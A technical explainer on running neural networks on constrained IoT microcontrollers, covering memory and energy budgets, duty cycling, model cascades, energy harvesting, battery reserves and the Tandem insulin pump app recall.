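# Machine learning on Internet of Things devices: the limits of processing, memory, storage and energy, and how much autonomy they allow

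## Small connected devices and what a machine learning model needs from them

The Internet of Things consists of physical objects, from wristwatches and light switches to factory pumps, that contain a small computer and exchange data over a network. In machine learning, a computer fits a mathematical model to many examples of a task instead of following rules written by hand. Since the late 2010s, engineers have increasingly run trained models on the devices themselves. A watch can then recognise a gesture, or a sensor on a pump can detect an unusual sound, without sending the raw recording to a data centre. Running the model on the device saves the energy needed to transmit the recording by radio, keeps personal data on the device, and works when the connection fails.

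The computers inside these objects are tiny, and engineers call them constrained devices. *Terminology for Constrained-Node Networks* (Bormann, 2026), a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards, describes them as lacking some abilities that people take for granted in an Internet-connected computer, often because of cost, size, weight or available energy. In practice they have too little memory, processing power or energy to run ordinary computer software. This limits what a model on the device can recognise and how quickly, and therefore how much people can safely leave the device to decide.

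### The parts of a device

Espruino's *Bangle.js 2*, the product page of a smartwatch that owners can program themselves, lists an accelerometer (which measures movement), a heart rate monitor, a compass, a pressure sensor and a GPS receiver. These sensors turn physical quantities into numbers and send them to a microcontroller, a small, cheap computer with its processor and memory on one chip. The processor runs at 64 MHz. The chip has 256 KB of working memory, called SRAM, which loses its contents when the power goes off. It also has 1 MB of flash, which is slower but keeps its contents without power, to store the program and any model. A separate chip adds another 8 MB of flash. A Bluetooth radio links the watch to a phone, and a vibration motor serves as an actuator, a part that acts on the physical world. A battery of 175 milliampere-hours (mAh) powers everything.

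The watch's running time is its battery capacity divided by the current it draws, and its parts draw very different currents. With the accelerometer taking 12.5 readings a second and little else switched on, the watch draws 0.3 mA and runs for about 24 days. The heart rate monitor adds 0.7 mA, and keeping the processor constantly active adds 3 mA. GPS adds 25 mA, enough to empty the battery in under seven hours. Actuators can also draw a lot of current. *SensWear* (Salami, Salami and Yiğitler, 2026) describes a smart ring with a 23 mAh battery, in which periodic vibration drew 5.8 mA on average, with peaks of 40 mA, while streaming motion and pulse data together drew 3.2 mA.

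The watch's gesture recognition shows how a model connects the parts. The accelerometer runs all the time, and after a sudden movement the software records the accelerations. If the owner has put a model in the watch's storage, the microcontroller runs it on the recording and passes the name of the gesture to the watch's apps. Each app's developer decides what the app does with that name.

### Classes of memory and energy

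Bormann sorts devices by memory, because the chips on the market fall into recognisable clusters. The IETF's steering group, the IESG, approved Bormann's document for publication on 9 July 2026 (*Document Action*, 2026), and it replaces a version from 2014. The table lists its five classes of microcontroller, C0 to C4, followed by its classes for phones and servers.

| Class | Working memory | Flash | Example | What the class can run |
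|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | far below 10 KB | far below 100 KB | ATtiny | Usually needs a larger device to reach the Internet securely |
| C1 | about 10 KB | about 100 KB | STM32F103CB | Internet protocols designed for small devices |
| C2 | about 50 KB | about 250 KB | STM32F103RC | Most of the protocols that a notebook runs |
| C3 | about 100 KB | 500 to 1,000 KB | STM32F103RG | Existing protocols, largely unchanged |
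| C4 | 300 to 1,000 KB | 1,000 to 2,000 KB | STM32F745 | A JavaScript interpreter, quite comfortably |
| C16 | 1 to 4 GB | ample | Smartphones | A general-purpose operating system |
| C19 | ample | ample | Servers | A general-purpose operating system |

The smartwatch, with 256 KB, sits between C3 and C4. The memory figure in the phone row is modest for a phone. *HARENA* (Burzer, King and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of models that recognise human activities from body-worn sensors, used a phone with 12 GB of memory, about 24,000 times as much as the 512 KB on its microcontroller. Microcontrollers are also cheaper and use less power. Those in *MicroNets* (Banbury, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) cost $3 to $8 and draw 0.1 to 0.3 watts, compared with roughly $750 and 8 watts for a phone and $9,000 and 250 watts for one data-centre processor of the time.

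Energy has its own classes, which turn on what runs out and when:

- **E0:** the limit applies to a single event. A light switch that harvests its energy from the press of the button has only that energy to send its signal.
- **E1:** the limit applies to a period, such as the days between two charges of a watch or the night for a solar-powered sensor. Phones belong here.
- **E2:** the limit applies to the whole life of the device, as in a sealed sensor that its owner throws away with the battery.
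- **E9:** there is no relevant limit, because the device runs on mains power. Servers belong here, and so does a smart lamp.

The two scales are independent. A C1 chip in a mains-powered lamp can run a very small model continuously for years. A C4 chip in a sealed sensor has room for a much larger model but may have only enough energy to run it a few times an hour.

A designer cannot count on next year's chip to make room for a bigger model. Bormann expects the boundaries between classes to move, but notes that Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, has less effect here than in personal computers. Manufacturers tend to use the gains to lower cost and power, and less often to add computing. The largest microcontroller that Banbury and colleagues used in 2020 had 512 KB of SRAM, the same as the one that Burzer and colleagues chose in 2026. This is weak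 evidence that memory has grown slowly, since researchers like familiar boards. Old chips also stay in service. Busoye, Busoye and Eigbe (2026), in *Deep Microcompression*, point to the ATmega328P, a chip with 2 KB of SRAM and 32 KB of flash that is used in cheap farm, medical and sensor equipment across much of the Global South.

### What a neural network takes from each part

Most recent work on these devices uses neural networks. A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. To produce one output y from inputs x₁ to xₙ, a layer computes

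y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The w's are the weights, numbers that the network learned earlier and that are now fixed; b is another learned number, and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. The values that pass between layers are called activations. Multiplying an input by a weight and adding the product to the running sum is one multiply-accumulate, or MAC, the basic unit of the network's arithmetic.

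The weights don't change between runs, so they can be stored in flash. The activations change with every new reading and must be kept in SRAM, but only while a later layer still needs them. A network's peak memory is the most working memory it needs at any moment. The MACs take processor time, which uses energy.

The number of weights, MACs and activations depends on the kind of layer. In a fully connected layer every output depends on every input, so 100 inputs and 50 outputs make 5,000 weights and 5,000 MACs but only 150 activations. A convolutional layer, the usual kind for pictures and sound, slides a few small filters across its input and uses the same weights at every position. Leaving out the b's, a layer with six filters of 5 by 5 weights has 150 weights. On a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, padded at the edges so that the output keeps its size, it does 117,600 MACs and produces 4,704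 activations. Designers usually cut the numbers from 32 bits to 8, a step called quantisation. At one byte per number, the weights take up 150 bytes of flash and the output takes up 4.6 KB of SRAM.

Whole networks differ in the same way. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (Zhang, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026) lists a detector of faulty machine sounds, made only of fully connected layers, that takes up 277 KB and does 264,000 MACs per run. The paper's image classifier, which is almost entirely convolutional, takes up 98.5 KB and does 12.5 million. The classifier is about a third of the size but does 47 times the arithmetic, so a designer can infer little about a model's speed from its file size.

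Working memory is often the first thing to run out. Busoye and colleagues tried to put a small network that reads handwritten digits on the ATmega328P. The compressed weights took up only 2.6 KB of the chip's 32 KB of flash, but the activations needed 5.7 KB of working memory and the chip has 2 KB, so the network did not fit. They then cut back the early layers. The new version had 16 KB of weights but only 1.3 KB of activations, and it ran. It took 2.8 seconds and an estimated 0.308 joules per picture and read 98.17% of the digits correctly, against 99.42% for the uncompressed network. Another solution is to add memory chips to the board. The board in *An Open-Architecture Dual-Core STM32-Based Neural Interface with Low-Latency On-Device AI for Neuromodulation* (2026) runs small models entirely on the microcontroller. For larger ones, it copies the weights from external flash into external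 working memory at start-up.

The model also shares the chip with other software. Zhang and colleagues ran a small speech model with only an optimised arithmetic library, and the model and program together took 28 KB of flash and 4.1 KB of SRAM. With an operating system and a general machine learning framework, the same model took 99 KB of flash and 11.8 KB of SRAM.

For whole networks of the same family, running time and energy use follow the number of MACs fairly closely. Banbury and colleagues measured many random networks from one family and found that running time rose in a straight line with the number of operations. The chip's power hardly changed from one network to the next, so energy, which is power multiplied by time, also rose with the number of operations. MACs are a poor guide for single layers. On an Arduino board, Zhang and colleagues found that one layer took about 60% as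 long as another despite doing twice the MACs, because its shape suited the processor's fast instructions.

*Towards Whole Hand and Wrist Kinematic Tracking with a Wearable A-Mode Ultrasound* (2026) describes a wearable probe that estimates the angles of the hand's joints. Its neural network takes 16.8 KB of flash (7% of what the chip has available) and 10.1 KB of working memory (16%), and each run takes 29.1 milliseconds and 0.73 millijoules. The network can account for only a small share of a device's power use. In *SilentWear* (2026), a wearable that recognises silently mouthed speech from muscle signals draws 20.5 milliwatts, of which sensing uses 15.3, data handling and radio 4.55, and the neural network 0.639. Halving the network's power use would extend the 27-hour battery life by less than half an hour.

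### Inference and training

Inference means running a trained network on new data. Training, which finds the network's weights beforehand, is far more demanding. A training program runs the network on an example, compares the output with the right answer, works backwards through the layers to see how each weight contributed to the error, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats. Burzer and colleagues allowed up to 100 passes over each set of recordings, the largest of which had 378,494 three-second windows before they held some back for testing. A device that only uses the trained network runs it once on each new window and never needs the backward step.

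This is why developers usually train models on large machines and copy the weights to the device. Heydari and Mahmoud (2025), in *Tiny Machine Learning and On-Device Inference*, expect commercial products to do the same. Researchers have studied lighter forms of training on the device, but in the usual arrangement a device will keep making the same mistake until somebody sends it new weights.

### How TinyML arose

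The field is called TinyML, short for tiny machine learning. *Efficient Neural Networks for Tiny Machine Learning* (2023) traces the earliest known publication on it to 2019. That year, Pete Warden and Daniel Situnayake's book *TinyML* popularized the name, and TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers appeared, the first deep learning framework built for such chips. *TensorFlow Lite Micro* (David, Duke and colleagues, 2020) explains how the framework's small interpreter reads a description of the network and executes it, which lets developers move the same model between otherwise very different chips. The work is somewhat older than the name; in 2017 researchers proposed pruned decision trees for chips with as little as 2 KB of SRAM. Deep networks followed these shallow models as designers found more efficient layers and better compression.

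*From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) defines TinyML as inference on devices that run on less than 1 milliwatt, often with 32 to 512 KB of SRAM. Heydari and Mahmoud give 25 to 300 milliwatts for microcontrollers doing the same work. The figures are compatible only if the first is an average over time and the chip sleeps between runs. The speech model that Zhang and colleagues measured uses 5.1 millijoules per run on the bare chip, so an average of 1 milliwatt would allow at most one run every five seconds and leave no power for the microphone.

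### Reporting, advising and acting

A model outputs a number or a label, and the consequences depend on what the designer connects that output to. Suppose a model on a smartwatch judges from pulse and movement that a runner's heart rate is dangerously high. The watch might report this by showing the pulse with a warning sign or sending it to a phone. It might advise the runner, with a buzz and a message, to slow down. Or it might act by sending a Bluetooth command that slows the treadmill. Autonomy, in the sense that matters for safety, means the decisions a device carries out without a person or a remote computer confirming them. Only the watch that slows the treadmill has any autonomy over the run. Bormann counts displaying information as a physical action, which is reasonable for a network engineer, but a warning on a screen leaves the choice with the runner.

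Devices that give advice are already common. The wrist device in *StrikeWatch* (2025) analyses a runner's gait and gives cues through a buzzer and a light during the run. It makes no decisions for the runner, but it does decide when to interrupt, and people will stop wearing a device that interrupts them wrongly too often.

All three versions of the watch could use the same network, with the same weights, peak memory and running time, but the consequences of an error differ. A runner who doubts a reading can check their pulse by hand, and can ignore a false buzz. A treadmill that brakes without reason may throw the runner off, and a runner who trusts it to brake may stop paying attention to the warning signs. Some devices have to act without waiting for a person. The ultrasound network, at 29.1 milliseconds, is fast enough to control a prosthetic hand, and no wearer could confirm each finger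 movement at that speed.

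## Set the time and energy budget

A designer should work out the deadline and the average power budget before training a model, because they determine much of the design. The deadline is the latest time at which an answer is still useful, and it depends on the decision the device has to make. The average power budget is the energy in the battery divided by the time it has to last. Together, these limits can rule out a decision that the model could make well.

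### Work back from the decision

Suppose a company wants to build a wristband that detects falls. In one version the band buzzes after a fall and, unless the wearer cancels, sends a call for help. In another it triggers an airbag belt, which has to fill before the wearer hits the floor. A fall may begin just after the model has finished a run, so the longest possible delay is

delay = interval between runs + time for one run + time to respond

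Help takes minutes to arrive, so the first version can run its model once a second, or even once every ten seconds. The airbag has far less time. If the belt must be full 0.3 seconds after the fall begins, and it takes 0.1 seconds to inflate and 0.05 seconds to run the model, a new run has to start at least every 0.15 seconds. In practice the interval would be shorter, because some of the movement has to be recorded before the model can recognise a fall.

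A long interval between runs delays answers, but the device need not miss anything, because the accelerometer can keep recording while the processor sleeps. Ten seconds of movement on three axes, at 50 readings a second and two bytes per number, takes 3,000 bytes, which fits even in the working memory of a class C1 chip. If the designer switches off the accelerometer too, the device does not record a fall that happens between runs.

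### Divide the battery by the days

Bormann recommends describing a device's energy supply with two quantities: the total energy available before the source runs out, in joules, and the average power the device can sustain, in watts. A battery's total energy is its capacity multiplied by its voltage. A wristband with a 200 mAh cell at 3.7 volts holds 0.74 watt-hours, or about 2,660 joules. To last a week (604,800 seconds), the band can use an average of at most 4.4 milliwatts.

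A microcontroller that drew 20 milliwatts without pause would empty this cell in 37 hours. It therefore has to sleep most of the time. The share of time in which a component is on is its duty cycle, D, and its average power is

P = D × power when on + (1 − D) × power when asleep

One run of 50 milliseconds every second is a duty cycle of 5%, which reduces the average power from 20 milliwatts to 1 milliwatt. If the accelerometer and the sleeping chip together use another 0.5 milliwatts, the total is 1.5 milliwatts and the cell lasts about 20 days.

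| Schedule | Average power | Life on 2,660 J |
|---|---|---|
| Processor always on | 20 mW | 37 hours |
| One run every 0.15 s (airbag belt) | 7.2 mW | 4.3 days |
| Limit for a seven-day life | 4.4 mW | 7 days |
| One run every second (call for help) | 1.5 mW | about 20 days |

The airbag version uses too much energy, although the chip is fast enough for it. The designer would have to fit a larger battery, ask the wearer to charge the band every few days, compute with less energy, or leave the airbag out.

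The call for help leaves 2.9 milliwatts for the radio, the buzzer and any faults. Bormann names three strategies for staying in contact: an always-on device remains connected, a low-power device sleeps for short periods but keeps its place on the network, and a normally-off device sleeps for so long that it has to rejoin the network when it wakes. The wristband could leave its radio off until somebody falls, but then a relative could not tell whether it was silent because nobody had fallen or because it had stopped working. It should therefore also send a short message at fixed times, and the budget has to include those messages.

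An ordinary radio uses a lot of energy listening, since a message may come at any time. *WakeMod* (2025) presents a module with a second, very simple receiver that waits for a wake-up signal and then switches on the main transceiver. The module draws 6.9 microwatts, so a week of listening would use about 4 joules of the wristband's energy.

### Allow for age and cold

A new cell delivers 2,660 joules in a warm room. Manufacturers commonly consider a lithium-ion cell worn out when its capacity falls to 80% of the original, so the designer should plan for about 2,130 joules, which lowers the seven-day power limit to 3.5 milliwatts.

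Cold reduces battery capacity further. Most batteries perform at about half their best level at −20 °C, and lithium-ion cells keep only about 12% of their room-temperature capacity at −40 °C, according to Lab Manager's *A Lithium Battery That Operates at -70 Degrees Celsius, a Record Low*. These figures are rough and cells differ widely, so a designer has to test the chosen cell at the temperatures where it will be used. If an old wristband cell also loses half its capacity to cold, about 1,070 joules remain and the limit is 1.8 milliwatts. The call for help still fits, with little to spare. A wrist keeps the cell warmer than this, but a sensor on a fence post has no body heat to warm it.

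The cold also raises a cell's internal resistance because lithium ions move more slowly. *Challenges and Prospects of Low‐Temperature Rechargeable Batteries* reviews studies in which, at −20 °C, the resistance to charge crossing the electrode surface accounts for nearly all of the cell's total. The supply voltage drops by the current times the internal resistance. If the resistance has risen to 10 ohms, a vibration motor that draws 40 milliamperes lowers the voltage by 0.4 volts, which may be enough to reset the chip. The device would then work normally while idle but fail when it tries to signal an alarm. A test in the cold should therefore include the largest current the device draws.

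### What a sleeping sensor misses

Duty cycling the sensor as well saves energy, but the device then misses some events. If the sensor is on for w seconds in every T seconds, and an event lasts d seconds, the chance that the sensor records at least part of it is (w + d)/T, up to a maximum of 1. The chance that it records the whole event is only (w − d)/T. With three seconds on in every ten, the sensor records at least part of a one-second event 40% of the time and all of it 20% of the time. A model trained on complete recordings may well fail on partial ones.

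Reading the sensor less often saves energy, but it distorts or misses fast movements. A sensor that takes f readings a second can correctly represent only vibrations slower than f/2 per second. At the smartwatch's 12.5 readings a second, the limit is 6.25 vibrations a second. A shake at 10 per second shows up in the data as a slow movement at 2.5 per second, and the model cannot tell the two apart. The readings are also 80 milliseconds apart, so a sharp knock can fall between two of them.

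How much a device misses by sampling less often or turning its sensor off depends on the event, so the designer needs recordings of real events, taken at a high rate with the sensor always on. Before building a lower-energy schedule, the designer can delete readings from these recordings to see what it would have missed.

### Wake a larger model only when it is needed

A cascade saves computation while keeping the sensor on. A small detector checks every reading and runs a larger model only when a reading looks suspicious or unclear. Researchers have used this method to listen for baleen whales from ocean gliders. *Energy Constrained Hierarchical Underwater Monitoring via Local Multi-Agent RAG* (2026) describes how a low-power first stage screens the sound continuously and passes on only candidate calls for more demanding analysis and radio transmission.

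The expected energy per reading is

E = E_small + P_idle × T + p × E_large

where E_small is the cost of one run of the detector, P_idle the power of the parts that never switch off, T the time between readings, E_large the cost of waking and running the larger model, and p the share of readings that wake it. That share has two parts:

p = π × a + (1 − π) × b

Here π is the proportion of readings that contain an event, a is the proportion of events that wake the larger model, and b is the proportion of ordinary readings that wake it by mistake.

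Ballet, Romdhane and colleagues measured these quantities for a heartbeat monitor in *Uncertainty-triggered wake-up enables energy-efficient, error-resilient edge AI with memristor front ends* (2026). Their detector is a chip built from memristors, components that hold a value without power, and uses 2.0 nanojoules per run. Waking a processor and running a neural network uses 3.2 microjoules, 1,600 times as much. The detector woke the processor for 99.8% of abnormal beats and 1.88% of normal ones. If one beat in a hundred is abnormal, p is just under 3%, and about two thirds of the wake-ups are false alarms. With a reading every 2 milliseconds, the system uses about 100 nanojoules per reading, 34 times less than if it ran the network every time.

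At one reading a second, closer to the pace of a real heart, the saving shrinks to a factor of 2.4 at the best supply voltage. The parts that never switch off draw 2.9 microwatts, or 2.9 microjoules each second, nearly as much energy as the network uses. These figures combine measurements on a real detector with simulations of the processor, and they exclude the sensor and the first stages of signal processing. The team also split the data by beat, so beats from one patient could appear in both the training and test sets, and detection rates may be worse for a new patient.

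On the wristband, a detector that uses 0.05 millijoules each second and wakes the 1-millijoule model 5% of the time would cut inference power from 1 milliwatt to 0.1 and extend battery life from about 20 days to about 51. Improving either model further would hardly help, because sensing and sleep take 0.5 of the remaining 0.6 milliwatts.

An event that the detector misses never reaches the larger model. If the detector catches 95% of falls and the larger model recognises 98% of those it receives, the wristband catches about 93%. Ballet and colleagues reduced this loss by waking the processor whenever the detector's scores for a normal and an abnormal beat tied or its output was invalid. When they lowered the detector's supply voltage until it made many errors, the system still classified abnormal beats almost as well as before, but 77.3% of normal beats woke the processor and most of the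 energy saving disappeared. A detector that fails this way drains the battery before it endangers the patient, so the designer should log how often it wakes the larger model.

False alarms matter most when events are rare and each one triggers something expensive. Gobieski, Lucia and Beckmann (2018), in *Intelligence Beyond the Edge*, give the example of a camera that photographs hedgehogs and sends the pictures over a long-range radio. Their measure is the number of useful pictures sent per joule:

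useful pictures per joule = p·t₊ / (E_sense + E_infer + [p·t₊ + (1 − p)(1 − t₋)] × E_send)

In this formula, p is the share of pictures that contain a hedgehog, t₊ is the share of those that the model recognises, and t₋ is the share of empty pictures that it rejects. They set p at 5% and assume that it takes 10 millijoules to take a picture, 26 to run the model and 23,000 to send the picture. A perfect model would then deliver about 19 times as many hedgehog pictures per joule as sending every picture. A model that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of picture would deliver only about 10 times as many, because half the pictures it sends are empty.

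The formula leaves out the hedgehogs that the camera missed, as Gobieski and colleagues point out. That is tolerable for wildlife pictures. For the wristband, the designer should first set the largest share of falls that the device may miss, then look for the cascade that uses the least energy within that limit.

### Run on harvested energy

Some devices have no battery. They collect energy from light, vibration, heat or radio waves and store it in a capacitor. The device switches on when the capacitor reaches a voltage V_on and off when it has fallen to V_off, and in between it can use

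E = ½ × C × (V_on² − V_off²)

where C is the capacitance. A capacitor of 100 microfarads that runs a chip from 3.3 volts down to 1.8 releases 0.38 millijoules. The wristband's 1-millijoule inference would need three such charges, so the power would fail twice in the middle of it. Each failure wipes the SRAM, and an ordinary program starts again from the beginning, fails at the same point and never finishes.

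Designers solve this by keeping the progress of the calculation in memory that survives a power cut. Most use FRAM, which, like flash, keeps its contents without power but takes much less energy to write. They must then decide how much to save and how often. Gobieski and colleagues compared the options on a 16 MHz microcontroller with 4 KB of SRAM and 256 KB of FRAM, which drew its energy from a radio transmitter a metre away. They ran three compressed networks, which recognised handwritten digits, human activities and spoken keywords.

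Ordinary code never finished when the power was intermittent. The established method divided the calculation into fixed-size tasks and repeated any task that a power failure interrupted. With eight steps per task, it always finished, but on a steady supply it took on average 13.4 times as long as ordinary code. With 128 steps per task, it could not finish any of the three networks on the smallest capacitor, because a single task needed more energy than one charge could supply.

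Their own system, SONIC, takes advantage of the fact that a neural network is mostly loops that repeat one small calculation. It writes the loop's position to FRAM after every step, and after a power failure the program continues from that position. SONIC took 1.45 times as long as ordinary code on a steady supply. The eight-step version used 6.9 times as much energy as SONIC, and 12.2 times as much as a variant of SONIC that also used the chip's circuit for fast vector arithmetic. The digit recogniser kept 99% accuracy and ran in about ten seconds on harvested energy. SONIC still spent 14% of its energy writing loop positions.

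Saving the position does not by itself guarantee a correct result. Suppose a running total in FRAM is 10 and the next step adds 5. The program writes 15, and the power fails before it can move the position forward. After the restart it adds 5 again and gets 20, so the network gives a wrong answer with no sign of an error. SONIC avoids this by never reading and overwriting the same location within one step. *Energy-Adaptive Checkpoint-Free Intermittent Inference for Low Power Energy Harvesting Systems* (Islam, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that begins such a step only if enough energy remains to complete it, so correct results depend on a good estimate of that energy.

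Islam and colleagues also trained each network so that a subset of its weights could work alone when energy was short. Using only this subset cut running time by a factor of 1.65 on average. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 93.4% on handwritten digits, from 86.3% to 81% on traffic signs and from 91% to 82.7% on human activities. The activity recogniser made almost twice as many mistakes in its low-energy mode. They tested this with a signal generator in place of a real harvester. If such a network triggers an action, whatever carries out that action needs to receive the mode along with the answer, and may need stronger evidence before acting in low-energy mode.

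The energy buffer also changes which network is best. Schubert, Kasper and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Time Optimization of Deep Neural Networks for Intermittent Learning on Microcontrollers*, save the state between layers, so each layer has to run on one charge. A network that uses little energy in total can be impossible to run because one layer needs more energy than one charge holds, while a network with a higher total can run. They therefore built a formula that predicts each layer's energy from its arithmetic and memory traffic, and used it to search 200 designs of a detector for faulty bearings. One design needed 94% less energy than the most accurate one, and both separated every faulty recording from the normal ones.

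Their predictions were off by 16.6%, weighted by energy, across training and inference steps together, but by 46.9% for inference alone. A designer whose device only runs a trained network should therefore leave a margin of about half, and measure on the real chip the layer that uses the most energy.

Other recent work tries to prevent power failures. The device in *Energy-Aware Multi-Exit TinyML for Smart Zero-Energy Devices* (2026) measures its capacitor voltage and starts only if the charge will cover the whole job. Its network can stop early with a quick answer. If that answer is ambiguous, the device measures the voltage again and runs the remaining layers only if the charge will cover them. *Managing Task Execution for Unknown Workloads in Batteryless IoT* (2026) aims to avoid every power failure by scheduling tasks on standard hardware. The survey *Energy-Aware Deep Learning on Resource-Constrained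 Hardware* (2025) covers Zygarde, a scheduler that also weighs the deadline and the model's uncertainty when it decides how many layers to run.

After a restart, a device also cannot tell whether it was off for milliseconds or minutes unless it has a clock that runs through the outage. *Magnetic Tunnel Junctions for Timekeeping in Intermittent Computing Systems* (2026) explains that a reading from before the outage may be out of date by the time the network has processed it. A device without such a clock should discard readings taken before the restart, and should not act on a result it began computing before then.

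Finishing a task later does not help if the event it should detect is already over. In *Now or Never*, Lee, Lee and Ko (2025) simulated 100 solar-powered sensors that listen for gunshots, fires and animal calls in a forest. When each sensor slept until it had recharged, the network covered 59.5% of the area on average. Coverage rose to 68.8% when neighbours avoided listening at the same time and passed unfinished work to whichever had more energy.

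Even this is optimistic. A sensor in the sun collected 300 microwatts but drew about 435 milliwatts when awake, so sunlight could keep it awake for about a minute a day. The simulation covered less than three hours, in which a sensor in the sun collects about 3 joules, while its 50 mAh battery holds more than 600 when full, so the coverage must have relied almost entirely on energy already in the batteries. The text also gives the energy for one inference as 6.07 millijoules, but the layer measurements add up to 6.07 joules, a thousand times more. At 300 microwatts, collecting 6.07 joules would take over five hours.

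Harvested energy suits decisions that can wait, such as whether a bearing has begun to wear. A device that must detect a gunshot needs a battery or a detector that uses much less energy.

### An insulin pump that ran down too soon

A budget can also fail because of software outside the device. Tandem Diabetes Care's t:slim X2 is a wearable pump that delivers insulin under the skin. Its Control-IQ software automatically adjusts the dose many times a day, using current and predicted glucose readings. The t:connect app on the wearer's phone shows the pump's data over Bluetooth and gives limited control of the pump.

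On 12 February 2024 Tandem released version 2.7 of the app for iPhones. Customers soon reported that their pumps were running down faster than expected, a company spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive. The app was crashing, and the phone's operating system kept restarting it. According to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Urgent Medical Device Correction Update* (2024), the app also repeatedly fetched far more data from the pump than it needed. The extra Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery. A pump with an empty battery stops delivering insulin, which can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition.

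Tandem released a corrected version, 2.7.1, on 18 March and wrote to customers on 26 March. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put the recall in its most serious class. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* lists 85,863 recalled devices in the United States, with 224 reported injuries by 15 April 2024 and no deaths. The recall was a correction, so customers kept their pumps.

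More than 98% of affected users installed the new version, but on 9 August Tandem warned customers that pumps were still running down on 2.7.1. It reported 107 confirmed adverse events and two hospital admissions with that version. Tandem had no further update to offer at that point, and advised users to charge the pump for 10 to 15 minutes a day, have it at or near full charge before going to sleep, and carry backup supplies.

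Version 2.8.2 followed on 20 August, with a change to save the pump's battery once its charge fell below 20%. In a press release the day before, Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) reported a total of 143 confirmed adverse events, meaning confirmed high blood sugar or a need for medical intervention. The FDA's count of 224 reported injuries is higher, but the company counted confirmed cases under its own definition. According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:connect mobile app* (2024), Tandem told customers on 9 October to delete the app, install 2.8.2 afresh and pair it with the pump again. The FDA gave the cause as a software design change.

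Tandem made all the corrections in the app, without updating the pump's own software. This was quick, but the pump's battery still depended on the phone working properly. A safer design would have the pump itself limit traffic, for example by answering only a fixed number of requests an hour. Repeated app crashes would then not empty the battery. Designers can test any connected device by placing it next to a faulty phone that requests all the device's data without pause and measuring how long the battery lasts.

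### Keep energy for the last alarm

Tandem's pump warns its wearer with a low-power alert and then an alarm before it shuts down. The company pointed out in its letter that people are more likely to miss an alert at night. The warning time also depends on how fast the battery drains. If the alert comes at a fixed level of charge and a fault triples the power use, the wearer has a third of the usual time to respond.

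The designer should therefore set aside energy by working back from the person who has to respond. The reserve has to keep the essential functions running until that person can act, sound the alarm repeatedly in the meantime, and pay for a safe stop:

reserve = (P_min × t + E_alarm + E_stop) / f

P_min is the power of the essential functions alone, t is the time a person may need to respond, and f is the fraction of its rated energy that an old, cold battery still delivers. For the wristband, let t be 12 hours, enough to cover a night. Sensing and sleep at 0.5 milliwatts take 22 joules, and buzzing for five seconds every ten minutes at 40 milliamperes takes 53 joules. To stop safely, the band sends a relative a message that monitoring has stopped. Ten attempts to send it over a long-range radio like the one on the hedgehog camera, at about 0.23 joules each, add 2 joules, for a total of 77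 joules. If the cell has lost a fifth of its capacity to age and half of the rest to cold, f is 0.4 and the reserve is about 190 joules, or 7% of the battery.

The designer subtracts this energy before dividing the rest by seven days. In the worst case the wristband's limit falls from 1.8 to about 1.6 milliwatts, so the 1.5-milliwatt design only just fits. The reserve works only if the device switches off everything else when the battery falls to that level, including the larger model, the display and replies to a phone that keeps sending requests. Otherwise the same fault that drained the battery will drain the reserve.

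What counts as a safe stop depends on the device. The wristband can stop and signal that it has stopped. An insulin pump can't stop for long without harming its wearer, so its reserve has to last until the wearer can charge it or switch to injections. An implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart to end a lethal rhythm, has no safe stop, and a surgeon has to replace it when its sealed battery runs low. Its replacement indicator therefore turns on when the battery falls to a set level, typically with about three months of normal operation left. The defibrillator can still monitor the heart and deliver shocks while the patient waits for surgery.

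## Fit the model into memory and storage

A model that meets the time and energy limits must also fit on the chip. It cannot run if it needs even slightly more memory than the chip has, whereas being slightly too slow only delays its answers. Designers can calculate most of the memory and storage a network needs before they train it. If it needs too much, they can store its numbers in fewer bits, remove part of it, train a smaller network, or change the order of the arithmetic. Most of these changes reduce accuracy or take extra time.

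### Calculate the flash and the peak memory

The weights take up

flash for weights = number of weights × bits per weight / 8 bytes

Google researchers published MobileNetV1 in 2017 for recognising pictures on phones. Its quarter-width version has a quarter as many channels in each layer as the full-width model. A channel is one of the grids of numbers that a layer outputs. With colour pictures of 96 by 96 pixels and two possible answers, such as "person" and "no person", the quarter-width version has about 208,000 weights. They take up 832 KB at 32 bits each, 208 KB at 8 bits and 104 KB at 4 bits.

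The rest of the program, which Zhang and colleagues break down into a description of the network and the code for each kind of layer, also needs flash. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) reports a build with a model file of 2,715,632 bytes for a board with the RP2040 chip, which had 2,093,056 bytes of flash for the whole program. The build failed because the program exceeded the available flash by 949,388 bytes. The model file alone was 622,576 bytes too large, and the other software accounted for the remaining 327 KB.

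While a layer runs, SRAM has to hold both its input and its output, so

peak memory = the largest value, over all layers, of (input + output + anything a later layer still needs)

In a plain chain of layers the last term is zero. The table covers the first five layers of the quarter-width MobileNet at one byte per number. After its first layer, MobileNet alternates depthwise layers, which filter each channel separately, with pointwise layers, which mix the channels at each position.

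| Layer | Input (bytes) | Output (bytes) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 96×96×3 = 27,648 | 48×48×8 = 18,432 | 46,080 |
| Depthwise | 48×48×8 = 18,432 | 48×48×8 = 18,432 | 36,864 |
| Pointwise | 48×48×8 = 18,432 | 48×48×16 = 36,864 | 55,296 |
| Depthwise | 48×48×16 = 36,864 | 24×24×16 = 9,216 | 46,080 |
| Pointwise | 24×24×16 = 9,216 | 24×24×32 = 18,432 | 27,648 |

No later layer needs more than 36,864 bytes, so the peak is 55,296 bytes. *Tiny Machine Learning* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) lists 55 KB for the same network on a real chip. At 32 bits per number, the peak is four times as high, 221,184 bytes.

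On Bormann's scale, a class C2 chip has about 250 KB of flash, enough for the 8-bit weights, but its 50 KB of working memory is too small to run the network. A C3 chip has about 100 KB of working memory, so it can run the network with about 45 KB left for everything else. The 32-bit version needs a C4 chip.

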